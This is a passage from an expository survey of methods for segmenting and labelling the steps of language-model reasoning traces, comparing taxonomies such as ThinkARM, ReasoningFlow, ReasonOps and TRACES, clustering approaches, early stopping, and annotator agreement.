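| Before "Wait" and "Let me" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Every sentence | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1 |
| No cuts | undefined | 0 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

With the usual *k*, making no cuts scores as well as cutting at the cue phrases. With a *k* of 2, the cue-phrase cuts get a perfect Pk score even though one boundary is in the wrong place. WindowDiff penalizes the error because there are two cue-phrase boundaries between sentences 2 and 4 but only one paragraph boundary. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* notes that changes in *k* make WindowDiff values hard to interpret and compare, and the effect can be large in a text as short as this one.

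The measures can also disagree on real data. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), software agents had marked the boundaries in their own work on programming tasks, and the first author tried to find them from the commands and outputs alone. In 13 runs with 40 boundaries, the author placed 62 marks and matched 24 boundaries within one step. The same number of random marks would have matched 11.5 on average, so the author's recall of 60% and precision of about 39% were clearly better than chance. But the author's Pk was 0.452, barely better than the 0.488 for random marks. The researchers blame the extra marks for the poor Pk and treat the number of matches as their main result, though they acknowledge choosing it after computing all the measures.

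## Step categories defined in advance

Researchers usually label the steps of a trace by defining a list of roles and having people or a language model pick one for each step. Some lists come from reading traces, and others draw on studies of students or on linguistics. The lists share many of their terms, but a sentence that counts as verification in one can count as planning or calculation in another.

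### Lists written after reading traces

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, which does not produce a separate trace, and identified six behaviours. In *initialization*, the model rephrases the task and gives its first thoughts. In *deduction*, it draws conclusions from its current approach. In *knowledge augmentation*, it brings in outside knowledge, and in *example testing*, it tries a hypothesis on examples or scenarios. In *uncertainty estimation*, it states how sure it is, and in *backtracking*, it abandons its approach and explores another.

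They chose these behaviours as targets for controlling a model and say that the list may be incomplete. The list has no label for planning. Its closest label to verification is example testing, so a sentence that repeats a multiplication to check it has no obvious label.

For every behaviour except initialization and deduction, the researchers averaged a model's internal activations over passages with that label and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model wrote made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. This suggests that the labels correspond to something inside the model. But they measured the effect on the text, so a vector that mainly makes words like "Wait" more likely might have given a similar result for backtracking.

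Bogdan and colleagues built on this list and use eight roles:

- problem setup: parsing or rephrasing the problem
- plan generation: stating or deciding on a plan
- fact retrieval: recalling facts, formulas or details of the problem without computing anything
- active computation: algebra, calculation or other manipulation that leads towards the answer
- uncertainty management: expressing confusion or re-evaluating, including backtracking
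- result consolidation: combining or summarising intermediate results
- self checking: verifying earlier steps or confirming them again
- final answer emission: stating the final answer

Planning and checking now have their own roles, but backtracking no longer does. Uncertainty management includes both sentences that abandon an approach and sentences that only express confusion, so a result for that role may not hold for backtracking in particular.

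### Schoenfeld's episodes

Schoenfeld's studies of students produced six categories, and a seventh, monitoring, was added later. Li, Zhang and colleagues use all seven to label sentences in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

| Label | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Read | repeats the question |
| Analyze | recalls relevant theory, deduces relationships or introduces symbols |
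| Plan | announces the next step |
| Implement | carries out a planned strategy |
| Explore | generates ideas or makes guesses |
| Verify | judges whether something is correct |
| Monitor | marks a transition or a hesitation, such as "But wait, hold on." |

Paragraphs have three further labels. A *General* paragraph works directly on the problem, an *Explore* paragraph leaves the main solution to look at possibilities, and a *Verify* paragraph checks a solution. Annotators labelled all of a solution's paragraphs before its sentences. They labelled 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences from 38 problems. The most common label changes from one sentence to the next were from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement and from Explore to Analyze.

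In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) turned this scheme into ThinkARM, a framework for labelling traces automatically. They added an eighth label, *Answer*, for sentences in which the model commits to a final solution. They also dropped the paragraph labels, which makes it simpler to compare many models, but they don't claim that sentences are the better unit.

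### Habits, stages and a four-way split

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) use fewer labels. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they look for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (dividing a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (working from the desired result towards the starting point). They have no label for ordinary calculation. Lee and colleagues object that this method shows whether a behaviour occurs but not how it fits into the rest of the trace.

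*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into much larger stages. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the model restates the problem (problem definition), works out an initial solution (bloom), recomputes it or tries other approaches to verify it (reconstruction), and settles on an answer (final decision). Reconstruction can happen several times. A quick correction during the bloom is not a separate stage.

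Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, drew on both the four habits and the eight roles to define four labels. A *Propose* step introduces a new idea, hypothesis or alternative path, and a *Deduce* step continues the current one with a calculation or a direct inference. A *Verify* step interrupts the reasoning to check a calculation, a condition or the approach. A *Backtrack* step identifies an error or a dead end, rejects the current branch and returns to an earlier state.

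### Labels for steps and for the links between them

In ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues label the steps and then label the links between them. The three main step labels are *Reasoning* for inference and calculation, *Planning* for introducing what comes next, and *Reflection* for opinions about earlier steps. Five more cover special cases of reasoning:

- *Fact*: knowledge from outside the problem and the earlier steps
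- *Restatement*: a repetition of something already in the text
- *Assumption*: a premise that the model marks as not necessarily true
- *Example*: a concrete instance of a general idea
- *Conclusion*: an intermediate or final answer to the question

Each of the 14 kinds of link runs from an earlier step to a later one.

| Link | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| infer | premise | result |
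| execute | plan | step that carries it out |
| restate | original statement | repetition |
| elaborate-fact | general fact | more specific fact |
| exemplify | concept | example of it |
| proceed | content that motivates a plan | plan |
| verify | any step | plan to check it |
| decompose | broad plan | smaller plan or case |
| backtrack | plan | alternative plan |
| positive | any step | reflection that affirms it |
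| negative | any step | reflection that denies or doubts it |
| uncertain | any step | reflection that expresses uncertainty or confusion |
| support | any step | separately derived step that states the same thing |
| attack | any step | step that contradicts or corrects it |

### Where the same activities fall

| Scheme | Planning | Computation | Verification | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
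| Venhoff and colleagues | no label | deduction | example testing, in part | backtracking |
| Bogdan and colleagues | plan generation | active computation | self checking | part of uncertainty management |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Plan | Implement | Verify, for sentences and paragraphs | no label |
| Li, Fan and colleagues (ThinkARM) | Plan | Implement | Verify | no label |
| Gandhi and colleagues | subgoal setting, in part | no label | verification | backtracking |
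| Marjanović and colleagues | no stage of its own | mostly bloom | reconstruction | no stage of its own |
| Li, Xi and colleagues | Propose, in part | Deduce | Verify | Backtrack |
| Lee and colleagues (ReasoningFlow) | Planning | Reasoning or Conclusion | a verify link to a plan | a backtrack link between two plans |

Most of these schemes allow only one label per step, even for a sentence that does two things. Lee and colleagues split such sentences and also allow a step to have several links. Steps in their data average 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links, depending on the model and the type of task.

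A single label also has to describe either what a sentence does by itself or what it contributes to the surrounding passage. According to Lee and colleagues, the eight roles in *Thought Anchors* describe the contribution to the passage, so every sentence in a check of the whole solution counts as self checking, even one that only multiplies two numbers. Anyone who wants to grade the calculations then has to separate them from the rest of the check. Li, Zhang and colleagues use two levels of labels, which record both, even in the case they call "Plan during Verify".

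Annotators who label backtracking as a link must identify both the plan the model left and the one that replaced it, whereas those who label it as a property of a step only have to recognise where the model gives up. This changes which cases count as backtracking. If a model rejects an answer and then repeats the same method, there is no second plan, so ReasoningFlow would record the rejection as a negative or attack link, not as backtracking.

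### Three sentences under three schemes

The table applies the published definitions to three sentences of the invented trace. Another reader could defend different choices in several cells.

| Sentence | Eight roles of Bogdan and colleagues | Paragraph and sentence labels of Li, Zhang and colleagues | ReasoningFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) Each hex digit is 4 bits, so 5 × 4 = 20. | active computation | General; Implement | Fact, then Conclusion, with an infer link |
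| (3) Wait, the leading 6 is 110, not 0110. | uncertainty management | General; Verify | Reasoning, with an attack link from the answer 20 |
| (4) Let me check by converting to decimal. | self checking | Verify; Plan | Planning, with a verify link |

The schemes nearly agree on sentence (2). In ReasoningFlow, the product is a conclusion because it answers the question.

Sentence (3) re-evaluates an earlier result, which fits the definition of uncertainty management, but self checking would also be reasonable. Its paragraph is still labeled General because most of the paragraph works on the problem. In ReasoningFlow, the "Wait" does not make the sentence a reflection, because the annotation guide warns against using that label for a sentence that opens subjectively but is itself part of the solution. There is also no backtrack link, because the model hasn't stated a plan that it could replace.

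The labels differ most for sentence (4). In the real 66666 trace, a similar proposal to work out the decimal value is labeled "plan generation", so even within the eight roles the label may depend on the word "check". ReasoningFlow also requires the annotator to identify what the model is checking, and in sentence (4) that could be either the answer 20 or the correction that follows it.

These choices change how common verification seems to be. If every sentence of the check counts, three of the seven sentences are verification, (4) to (6). Under the sentence labels of Li, Zhang and colleagues, only (3) is Verify, while (4) is Plan and (5) and (6) can both be Implement. But their paragraph label puts all four sentences of paragraph 3 under Verify.

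### A written rule for close cases

Definitions rarely settle every case, so some annotation instructions include rules for choosing between two labels. Li, Xi and colleagues call their rule the "Pivot vs. Progress" test. The language model that labels the steps receives the current step and the one before it. If the current step carries out the mathematics, spells out the logic or states a direct consequence of the previous step, it is progress and is labelled Deduce. If it introduces a new angle or speculation, it is a pivot and is labelled Propose. The instructions list "Thus" and "So" as signs of progress, and "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as signs of a pivot.

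Another rule requires the model to judge only the current step. The researchers added it because even strong models sometimes gave a step the label that belonged to the previous step.

In the invented trace, sentence (2) is Deduce under the test. The test helps less with sentence (4), because converting to decimal is a new angle but also the start of a check, and the test only decides between Propose and Deduce. Sentence (3) could be Verify or Backtrack. The instructions reserve Verify for a step that checks the current path without yet abandoning it. The model abandons the answer 20 but keeps the method of counting bits digit by digit, so Verify fits better.

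A step's label can also reflect its cue words more than its content. Li, Xi and colleagues print a labelled trace in which the sentence "Perhaps at x = 0, but y = -4, not on rotated." has the label Propose, although its second half rejects the proposal.

They used the labels to compare traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same 100 problems. Propose accounted for 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's, while Deduce accounted for 62.0% and 74.6%, respectively. Verify and Backtrack together made up less than 5% of each model's steps. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b.

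The researchers think this branching explains why models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored lower than models trained on gpt-oss-120b's. Scores generally improved when they removed the traces with the most branching. But labelling every trace would have cost too much, so they identified those traces by counting words such as "Perhaps", or by checking how many more steps DeepSeek-R1 took than gpt-oss-120b on the same problem. The improvement is therefore evidence about branching, but not much evidence about the quality of the labels.

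### How reasoning models divide their text

In ThinkARM, Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving the same 100 olympiad-level problems. The table gives the lowest and highest share of tokens among the models in each group.

| Label | Seven reasoning models, traces and answers | Five models without reasoning traces | Three proprietary reasoning models, answers only |
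|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 24.5–30.8% | 13.0–22.8% | 23.0–31.9% |
| Plan | 4.2–7.8% | 4.3–13.6% | 6.5–8.6% |
| Implement | 34.4–37.5% | 40.8–65.8% | 35.3–52.3% |
| Explore | 9.2–14.0% | 0.2–2.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Verify | 8.9–12.0% | 3.4–4.8% | 4.3–6.8% |

Exploration is the step category that differs most between reasoning models and the others. This difference depends on which text is available. The proprietary models also reason before answering, but their developers don't release the traces, and the visible answers contain hardly any exploration.

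A model can spend a smaller share of its tokens on implementation and still write more of it. Qwen-3-32B allows the cleanest comparison because it can run with or without a reasoning trace. With the trace, Implement's share of tokens fell from 65.8% to 36.9%, but its length rose from 1,742 to 4,767 tokens per problem. Verify rose from 91 to 1,363 tokens per problem, and Explore from 26 to 1,495.

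The gap in execution also depends on having separate labels for analysis and implementation. Together, the two labels cover 60% to 67% of the tokens from the reasoning models and 63% to 80% from the models without traces, so the ranges overlap. Venhoff and colleagues used a single label for deduction and found that it covered similar shares of the sentences from reasoning and ordinary models. Their tasks were more varied and their responses much shorter, so the single label may not be the only reason for the similarity.

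Verification looks rarer here than in the work of Kang and colleagues, whose "reflections" include fresh calculations that ThinkARM may label Implement.

To study the order of the roles, Li, Fan and colleagues measured positions in each trace as a percentage of its length. Read is common at the start and drops quickly. Analyze, Plan and Explore also decline, but more gradually. Implement peaks in the middle, Verify rises steadily, and Monitor is most common near the beginning and the end. Answer is almost absent until the last part.

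These are averages, and single traces go back and forth much more. The researchers looked for short sequences of roles that distinguish one group of texts from another. The sequence from Explore to Monitor best separated reasoning traces from the same models' final answers and from the responses of models without traces. Length could explain some of this result, because the analysis recorded only whether a sequence occurred in a text, and a long trace has more chances to contain it.

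They also take the different vocabulary of each role as a sign that the labels capture real differences in behaviour. For example, Verify sentences often contain words like "wrong", while Monitor sentences contain words like "confusing". This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 chose the labels by reading those same words.

The shares also depend on the problems, so a typical verification share for reasoning models holds only for a particular set of problems. When Qwen-3-32B produced a reasoning trace, Verify made up 55.9% of its tokens on 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K, compared with 10.5% on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1's share was slightly lower on GSM8K, at 8.2% compared with 10.2%.

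ThinkARM can also show what is missing from models' traces after training makes them shorter. The table compares a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with three versions that other researchers trained to use fewer tokens.

| Model | Average tokens | Verify tokens | Verify share | Implement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% | 34.4% |
| Arora and Zanette's method | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% | 36.9% |
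| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% | 39.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% | 34.0% |

Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that these methods affect reasoning in different ways, and that Arora and Zanette's preserves more of the original pattern. But the more a method shortens the reasoning, the more the share of verification falls, so the amount of shortening could matter more than the method. Li, Fan and colleagues also describe L1 as shifting towards implementation, but their figures don't support this.

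### What the links show about checks and errors

In ReasoningFlow's data, checks on a step just written were about three times as common as checks on a finished answer. The stages defined by Marjanović and colleagues have no separate place for the more common kind, because verification begins only after the initial solution. When a check on a just-written step led to an explicit correction, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected statement contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original statement.

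The links between reflections and the steps they comment on show that a model's comments on its own work carry some information about whether those steps are correct. On mathematics and science questions, another language model judged 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models commented on positively to be correct. The figure was 66.2% for steps with uncertain comments and still 45.6% for steps with negative ones.

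Links also let researchers trace an error forward. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and the remaining 6.0% led to a correct one. Methods that discard any solution containing an error may therefore reject many traces whose answer never depended on it.

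"No connection" means no series of links leads from the error to the answer. A language model supplied nearly all of the links, and any link it missed could make an error look unused. An error can also influence a model without serving as a premise, for example by leading it to try another approach. Lee and colleagues found that their links correspond poorly to a causal measure based on masking attention.

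The reasoning models were very similar to one another in how often each combination of two step labels and a link occurred. On a measure where zero means identical, the difference between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 was 0.010, while the difference between two ordinary models from the same families was 0.083. The frequencies varied more by type of task than by model. Mathematics traces had more inferences that led directly to further inferences, and science traces had more conclusions that supported earlier conclusions.

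The Assumption label identifies false statements that a model makes on purpose. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false and derives an impossibility from it. A label that only marks steps as true or false would count this assumption as a mistake, although the proof depends on it. Lee and colleagues found 161 proof-by-contradiction patterns and 2,514 patterns in which the model worked through alternative cases one after another. Together these account for 41.9% of all assumptions.

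## Step categories derived from the traces themselves

A list of roles written in advance can miss unexpected behaviours. Some researchers therefore group similar steps first and name the groups afterwards. The groups depend on what the researchers compare, such as the opening words of sentences, labels that a language model writes without a fixed list, or a model's internal activations.

### Grouping steps by their first three words

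Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. They found their categories in five stages:

1. Take the first three words of every sentence, skipping numbers and symbols.
2. Keep an opening if it appears in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks and all its words are among the 2,000 most common in the collection. This left 5,464 openings.
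3. Turn each opening into a vector with an embedding model, which gives phrases with similar meanings similar vectors.
4. Sort the vectors with K-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. Try six to eleven groups and choose the number at which a language model's labels agree best with the groups.

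Agreement was highest with seven groups, at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.693. The word filter removes openings like "the double bond", which is common in chemistry but doesn't indicate what a step does. A language model then named the groups, which Lee, Queen and Zou call operators.

| Operator | Common openings | What the step does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | let me think; let me check; let me verify | starts a new operation |
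| Qualifying | hmm; but the problem; but let me | adds a caveat or complication |
| Grounding | I need to; the question is; looking at | refers to facts or given information |
| Inferring | so the answer; thus final answer; yes | draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | alternatively perhaps; for example if; so perhaps | considers a tentative possibility |
| Backtracking | wait; wait no; wait let me | signals a possible error |
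| Constraining | we need to; now we need; so we need | states a necessary condition |

The openings also set the step boundaries, since a step starts at a sentence with an accepted opening and continues until the next such sentence. Unlike other cue-phrase methods, this one takes its phrases from the data, but it still labels a step by its opening alone, so a step that opens with "Let me check" is always labeled Initiating, whatever follows.

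In the invented trace, "let me check" in sentence (4) and "so the answer" in sentence (7) are accepted openings. "Each hex digit" in sentence (2) is probably too specialised to be accepted, and "wait the leading" in sentence (3) is probably too rare. If so, the objection in (3) belongs to the same step as the error it corrects. If the model had written "Wait." as a separate sentence, the objection would be in a Backtracking step, because "wait" alone is an accepted opening.

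None of the seven operators is verification. The whole check in sentences (4) to (6) would probably be labeled Initiating, the same label as a step that begins "let me think". Lee, Queen and Zou write that their embeddings correctly separate "let me think" from "let me verify", but both phrases appear under Initiating in their table.

### Whether the judges recognise functions or phrases

To validate the groups, Lee, Queen and Zou gave three language models each group's name, description and 12 most common openings, then had them sort 350 new steps, 50 from each group. The models chose the right group for 69.7% to 76.0% of the steps, compared with 14.3% by chance. Adding three example steps per group raised the lowest score to 74.6%.

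However, the right answer was the group that a step's first words belonged to, so a judge could match "Wait, no" to a list of phrases containing "wait" without considering what the step does. The lists covered only 84 of the 5,464 openings, so the judges must sometimes have gone beyond exact matches, but similar wording may have been enough. The test shows that the groups are recognisable, but not that they describe functions. Hiding the opening words from the judges, or comparing the groups with labels from people who had never seen them, would test that better.

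The paper's labelled example, in which a model looks for the integer roots of an equation, gives some reason for doubt. The sentence "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" is labelled Qualifying, although it states a conclusion. "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" is labelled Hypothesizing, although it follows from a theorem the model has just recalled.

Lee, Queen and Zou also tested whether the names were stable. A language model named the groups 30 times, using different example steps each time. Descriptions of the same group had a median similarity of 0.660, compared with 0.565 for descriptions of randomly mixed steps. Since the groups and their most common openings stayed the same, the test doesn't show whether another round of clustering would find the same groups.

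### How much a Backtracking step reconsiders

In many taxonomies, backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning. To see how often that happened, Lee, Queen and Zou sampled 1,294 Backtracking steps from traces on GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each trace and judged how much the model that wrote it reconsidered between the sampled step and the next Backtracking step.

In 85.4% of cases, the model only rechecked a local detail, such as a calculation or a fact. In 12.8% it reopened one part of the problem, and in 1.6%, or about 21 cases, it changed its strategy. The results for 192 Hypothesizing steps were similar, at 80.2%, 18.2% and 1.6%.

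Lee, Queen and Zou conclude that backtracking is mostly local. But the figures suggest that "Backtracking" is the wrong name for this category. Under the definitions of Li, Xi and colleagues, many of these local rechecks would probably be Verify, not Backtrack. A count of Backtracking operators is therefore a poor measure of how often models give up an approach. The exact percentages depend on a single language model's judgment.

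### Predicting the model and the answer

A label can help predict something even if its name is misleading. Lee, Queen and Zou trained a classifier to identify which of the 12 models had written a trace, using 117 features describing the operators and their order and 8,000 features based on the words in the openings. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance, and mostly confused related models, such as two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Much of this accuracy may come from each model's characteristic phrases.

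Another predictor used only the sequence of operators to distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem. Its score is the probability that it would rank a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.701 across six benchmarks and 0.801 on AIME. Trace length alone reached 0.507, and the share of Backtracking steps reached 0.594. The predictor still reached 0.664 when given only the first half of each trace.

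These scores are better evidence that the operators carry information, because the predictor was not given the wording. But the attempts at each problem came from all 12 models, which differ in accuracy and in their mix of operators, so the predictor could have learned to recognise the stronger models instead of the better attempts. Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge that the operator frequencies partly reflect patterns specific to each model. Comparing only attempts by the same model would show how much this matters.

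The grading may also contain errors. The example trace about integer roots is marked incorrect, although 1 and −2 are the only integer roots of its equation. The model might have given a different final answer, or the grader might have rejected a correct one.

Lee, Queen and Zou also compared easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, with hard ones, which fewer than a third solved. They grouped Initiating, Grounding, Inferring and Constraining as "committal" operators and the other three as "reflective" ones. On easy problems, the committal share exceeded the reflective share by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect ones. On hard problems, the gap was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, which was not a significant difference.

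They say reflection harms performance on easy problems and helps more on hard ones. The data don't establish either effect, since a model may reflect more on an easy problem because it is already struggling with it.

### Merging labels that a language model suggests

For *TRACES*, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to label steps without giving it a list of roles. They sampled 100 traces from two models on MATH problems and cut them at blank lines, which gave 6,897 steps. GPT-4o-mini produced 162 different labels for one model's steps and 179 for the other's. The researchers merged these by hand into 13 types, with "Other" as a possible fourteenth:

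- **Setting up:** problem restatement, context repetition, definition recall
- **Working:** formula substitution, symbolic transformation
- **Analysing:** edge case, pattern recognition
- **Commenting and exploring:** exploration, interpretation, self-talk
- **Checking and finishing:** verification, heuristic or intuition, final conclusion

GPT-4o-mini suggested the original labels, but people decided which labels to keep separate. They merged "Plan of Action" into self-talk, so the final list has no planning category. They put "Confirmation" under verification for one model's steps and under self-talk for the other's.

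To test the taxonomy, the researchers trained small classifiers to recognise verification, exploration and self-talk from the text. The classifiers learned the original labels fairly well but could not learn them once the researchers had shuffled them among the steps. This shows that GPT-4o-mini labelled the steps with some consistency. It could have done so by relying on cue words, however, and the researchers did not compare its labels with human judgments.

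### Using the labels to stop a trace early

*TRACES* uses its labels to stop a model that keeps writing after finding the answer. The researchers first took traces that ended correctly and made models answer after every step, to find the earliest step at which they gave the right answer. On average, that step came within the first third of the trace.

Problem restatement and definition recall were more common before that step, while verification and final conclusion were more common after it. The researchers call these pairs "constructive" and "evaluative". After each new step, a program calculates

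R = C / (C + E),

where C and E are the numbers of constructive and evaluative steps so far. Other types don't affect R. If R stays below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the program stops the trace and asks for an answer.

In the invented trace, the first paragraph restates the problem, so R is 1. The second is probably formula substitution, which leaves R unchanged, and the third is verification, which lowers R to 1/2. Even with a threshold of 0.6, the program would not stop, because R has been below the threshold for only one step.

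The accuracy loss depends on the threshold. With Qwen3-8B on MATH problems, a threshold of 0.5 saved 27% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.0%. A threshold of 0.7 saved 55%, but accuracy fell to 80.2%.

Simple token limits, set from the average trace length for each model and benchmark, matched the label-based method or beat it by up to 2 to 4 points of accuracy at the same length. Restatements naturally come early and conclusions late, so R may mainly measure how far a trace has progressed. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the average length beforehand.

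### Grouping sentences by internal activations

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, grouped sentences by the model's internal activations. For each of nine reasoning models, they collected traces on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few components. Theirs had between 5 and 50 components and could use only three for each sentence.

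Each component is a category derived from the activations. A language model wrote a title and description for each category after reading the 100 sentences that activated the component most strongly and 100 others from the same category.

Some of these categories separate steps that a broader list would combine. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest example of one category is "Now, perform the multiplication:", while another category covers the numerical work itself. The separation between announcing a calculation and doing it is incomplete, because the first category's description also includes carrying out calculations.

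Other categories follow the subject of the text, such as "Legal Findings and Conclusions" and "Issue Spotting", which covers legal claims and defences. The lists for the three smallest models trained with reinforcement learning have no category for verification or backtracking. These models may rarely check their work, or ten categories may be too few to include a separate one for checking.

Venhoff and colleagues also had a person name 15 categories from one model without seeing the generated titles. Eight of the person's labels matched the generated ones, six matched partly and one didn't match. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the subject, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the language model tended to describe a function, as in "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers prefer the language model's labels. But they had prompted it to find a cognitive function,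 so it would probably have proposed one even for a group based on subject matter.

Their intervention gives stronger evidence that the categories matter. A base model, the version without reasoning training, generated the solution. Wherever its predicted next token differed from the reasoning model's, the researchers identified the category active in the reasoning model and added that category's vector to the base model's activations. They had trained these vectors to bring the base model's next-token predictions closer to the reasoning model's.

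In two models trained with reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on MATH and GSM8K. With randomly chosen categories, it closed only 20% to 28%. The choice of category therefore affects how well the vectors work, but the researchers didn't train vectors for a competing set of categories, which might have worked just as well.

The results also depend on how a model learned to reason. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method closed only 11% of the gap on average. In one of them, 82% of the interventions on MATH problems used the vector for "Problem Restatement". Restating the problem probably doesn't account for most of the differences between the two models, so that category title may describe whole sentences better than the individual tokens at which the researchers intervened.

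### How many categories there are

The number of categories depends partly on how researchers score the groupings. Lee, Queen and Zou chose the number that gave the highest agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Number of groups | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |

Seven is the best number of groups in this range, but it is only slightly better than nine. Sonnet 4.6 sorted the 350 steps into seven groups with 69.7% accuracy, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65, the same as for nine groups in the table. The criterion also favours groups with distinctive wording, so it could reject a useful role that a reader can recognise only from context.

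Venhoff and colleagues averaged three scores from a language model: how well it could recognise a category's sentences from the description, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how many pairs of categories had clearly different meanings. The average tended to rise with the number of categories, so they looked for the point where the gains levelled off rather than the highest score, which would have favoured long lists. The gains levelled off at 10 to 20 categories overall, but earlier for some models, and the lists they used have 5 to 15.

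They also trained a 15-category autoencoder for one model five times from different random starts. They counted categories from different runs as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, and on average 93.3% of the categories had a match in another run. But they report elsewhere that different categories within the same autoencoder usually had similarities near 1. If that was true here, different categories could have been counted as matches. A set of 15 categories could also be stable but too coarse or too fine.

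*TRACES* cites a range of 10 to 20 types to support its own 13 or 14, although that range came from sentences on many subjects, not paragraphs of mathematics. In its early-stopping experiments, merging the 13 types into six, four, three and finally two hardly changed the trade-off between accuracy and tokens used. Two labels, early and late reasoning, were almost enough to decide when to stop, but they put a check and a final conclusion in the same category.

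## How labels are assigned and how far annotators agree

A list of roles is only useful if different annotators apply it the same way. In most projects, people label a small sample, the researchers test language models against it, and the best model labels the rest. The reliability of the labels depends on the instructions, how much of the trace the annotator can see, and who decided where the steps end.

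### Guidebooks and gold sets

Li, Zhang and colleagues first drafted a guidebook that defined each label and gave examples. Two of them each used it to label five of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, found where it was ambiguous, and revised it. They then trained three annotators, who labelled the remaining solutions.

They used these human labels to test language models on the full set of paragraphs and sentences. The table gives the share of labels that matched.

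| Model and unit | Basic prompt | With labelled examples | With the guidebook | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, paragraphs | 44.4% | 55.9% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4.1, sentences | 59.5% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paragraphs | 46.0% | 64.7% | 72.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, sentences | 59.0% | 62.8% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o, paragraphs | 38.8% | 53.7% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
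| GPT-4o, sentences | 47.5% | 50.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% |

The guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 30 points on paragraphs but only 8 on sentences. Paragraphs have three possible labels, so random guessing would get a third of them right, and GPT-4o did little better than that with the basic prompt. The label names may explain part of the difference. "General" means working directly on the problem, which the name doesn't suggest, while "Plan" and "Read" have roughly their ordinary meanings. Examples helped less than the guidebook did, and adding them to the guidebook made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly worse.

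For ThinkARM, Li, Fan and colleagues built a larger gold set, the human labels against which models are tested. They labelled by hand every response to 9 of their 100 problems, a total of 7,067 sentences. GPT-5 matched 86.33% of the labels and GPT-4.1 matched 86.10%, a difference of about 16 sentences. They chose GPT-5 to label the full collection, but with only nine problems in the test, GPT-4.1 might have scored higher on a different selection.

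### What the annotator can see

The right label for a sentence like (5) in the invented trace depends on its context. Li, Fan and colleagues give GPT-5 the guidebook, the earlier text and the labels it has already assigned, and ask it to justify each new label. Including the earlier labels may help keep the labeling consistent, but one wrong label could also lead to others.

Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problem and the whole trace, already cut into sentences. GPT-4o labelled every sentence in one response and listed the earlier sentences that each one depended on. Each label could therefore reflect what came later in the trace. In the invented trace, the model carries out the check announced in sentence (4), but an annotator who had read only that far wouldn't know this. Labels made with hindsight suit a study of finished traces, but a program that has to act while the model is still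 writing can't use them.

The prompt allowed several labels per sentence, although the analysis puts each sentence in one category. Its definition of final answer emission included earlier sentences that contain the final answer. Sentence (6), for example, could receive two labels because it calculates the number of bits and gives the answer, 19.

Lee and colleagues also have a model label all the steps of a trace at once. In early tests the model sometimes marked no step as a conclusion, so they now ask it to choose the conclusions in a second pass. To find the links, they ask the model about one step at a time and offer only the kinds of link that the step's label allows. This rules out some impossible combinations, but a wrong step label can also make the right link unavailable.

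### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree, especially if one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two annotators have labelled the same items:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

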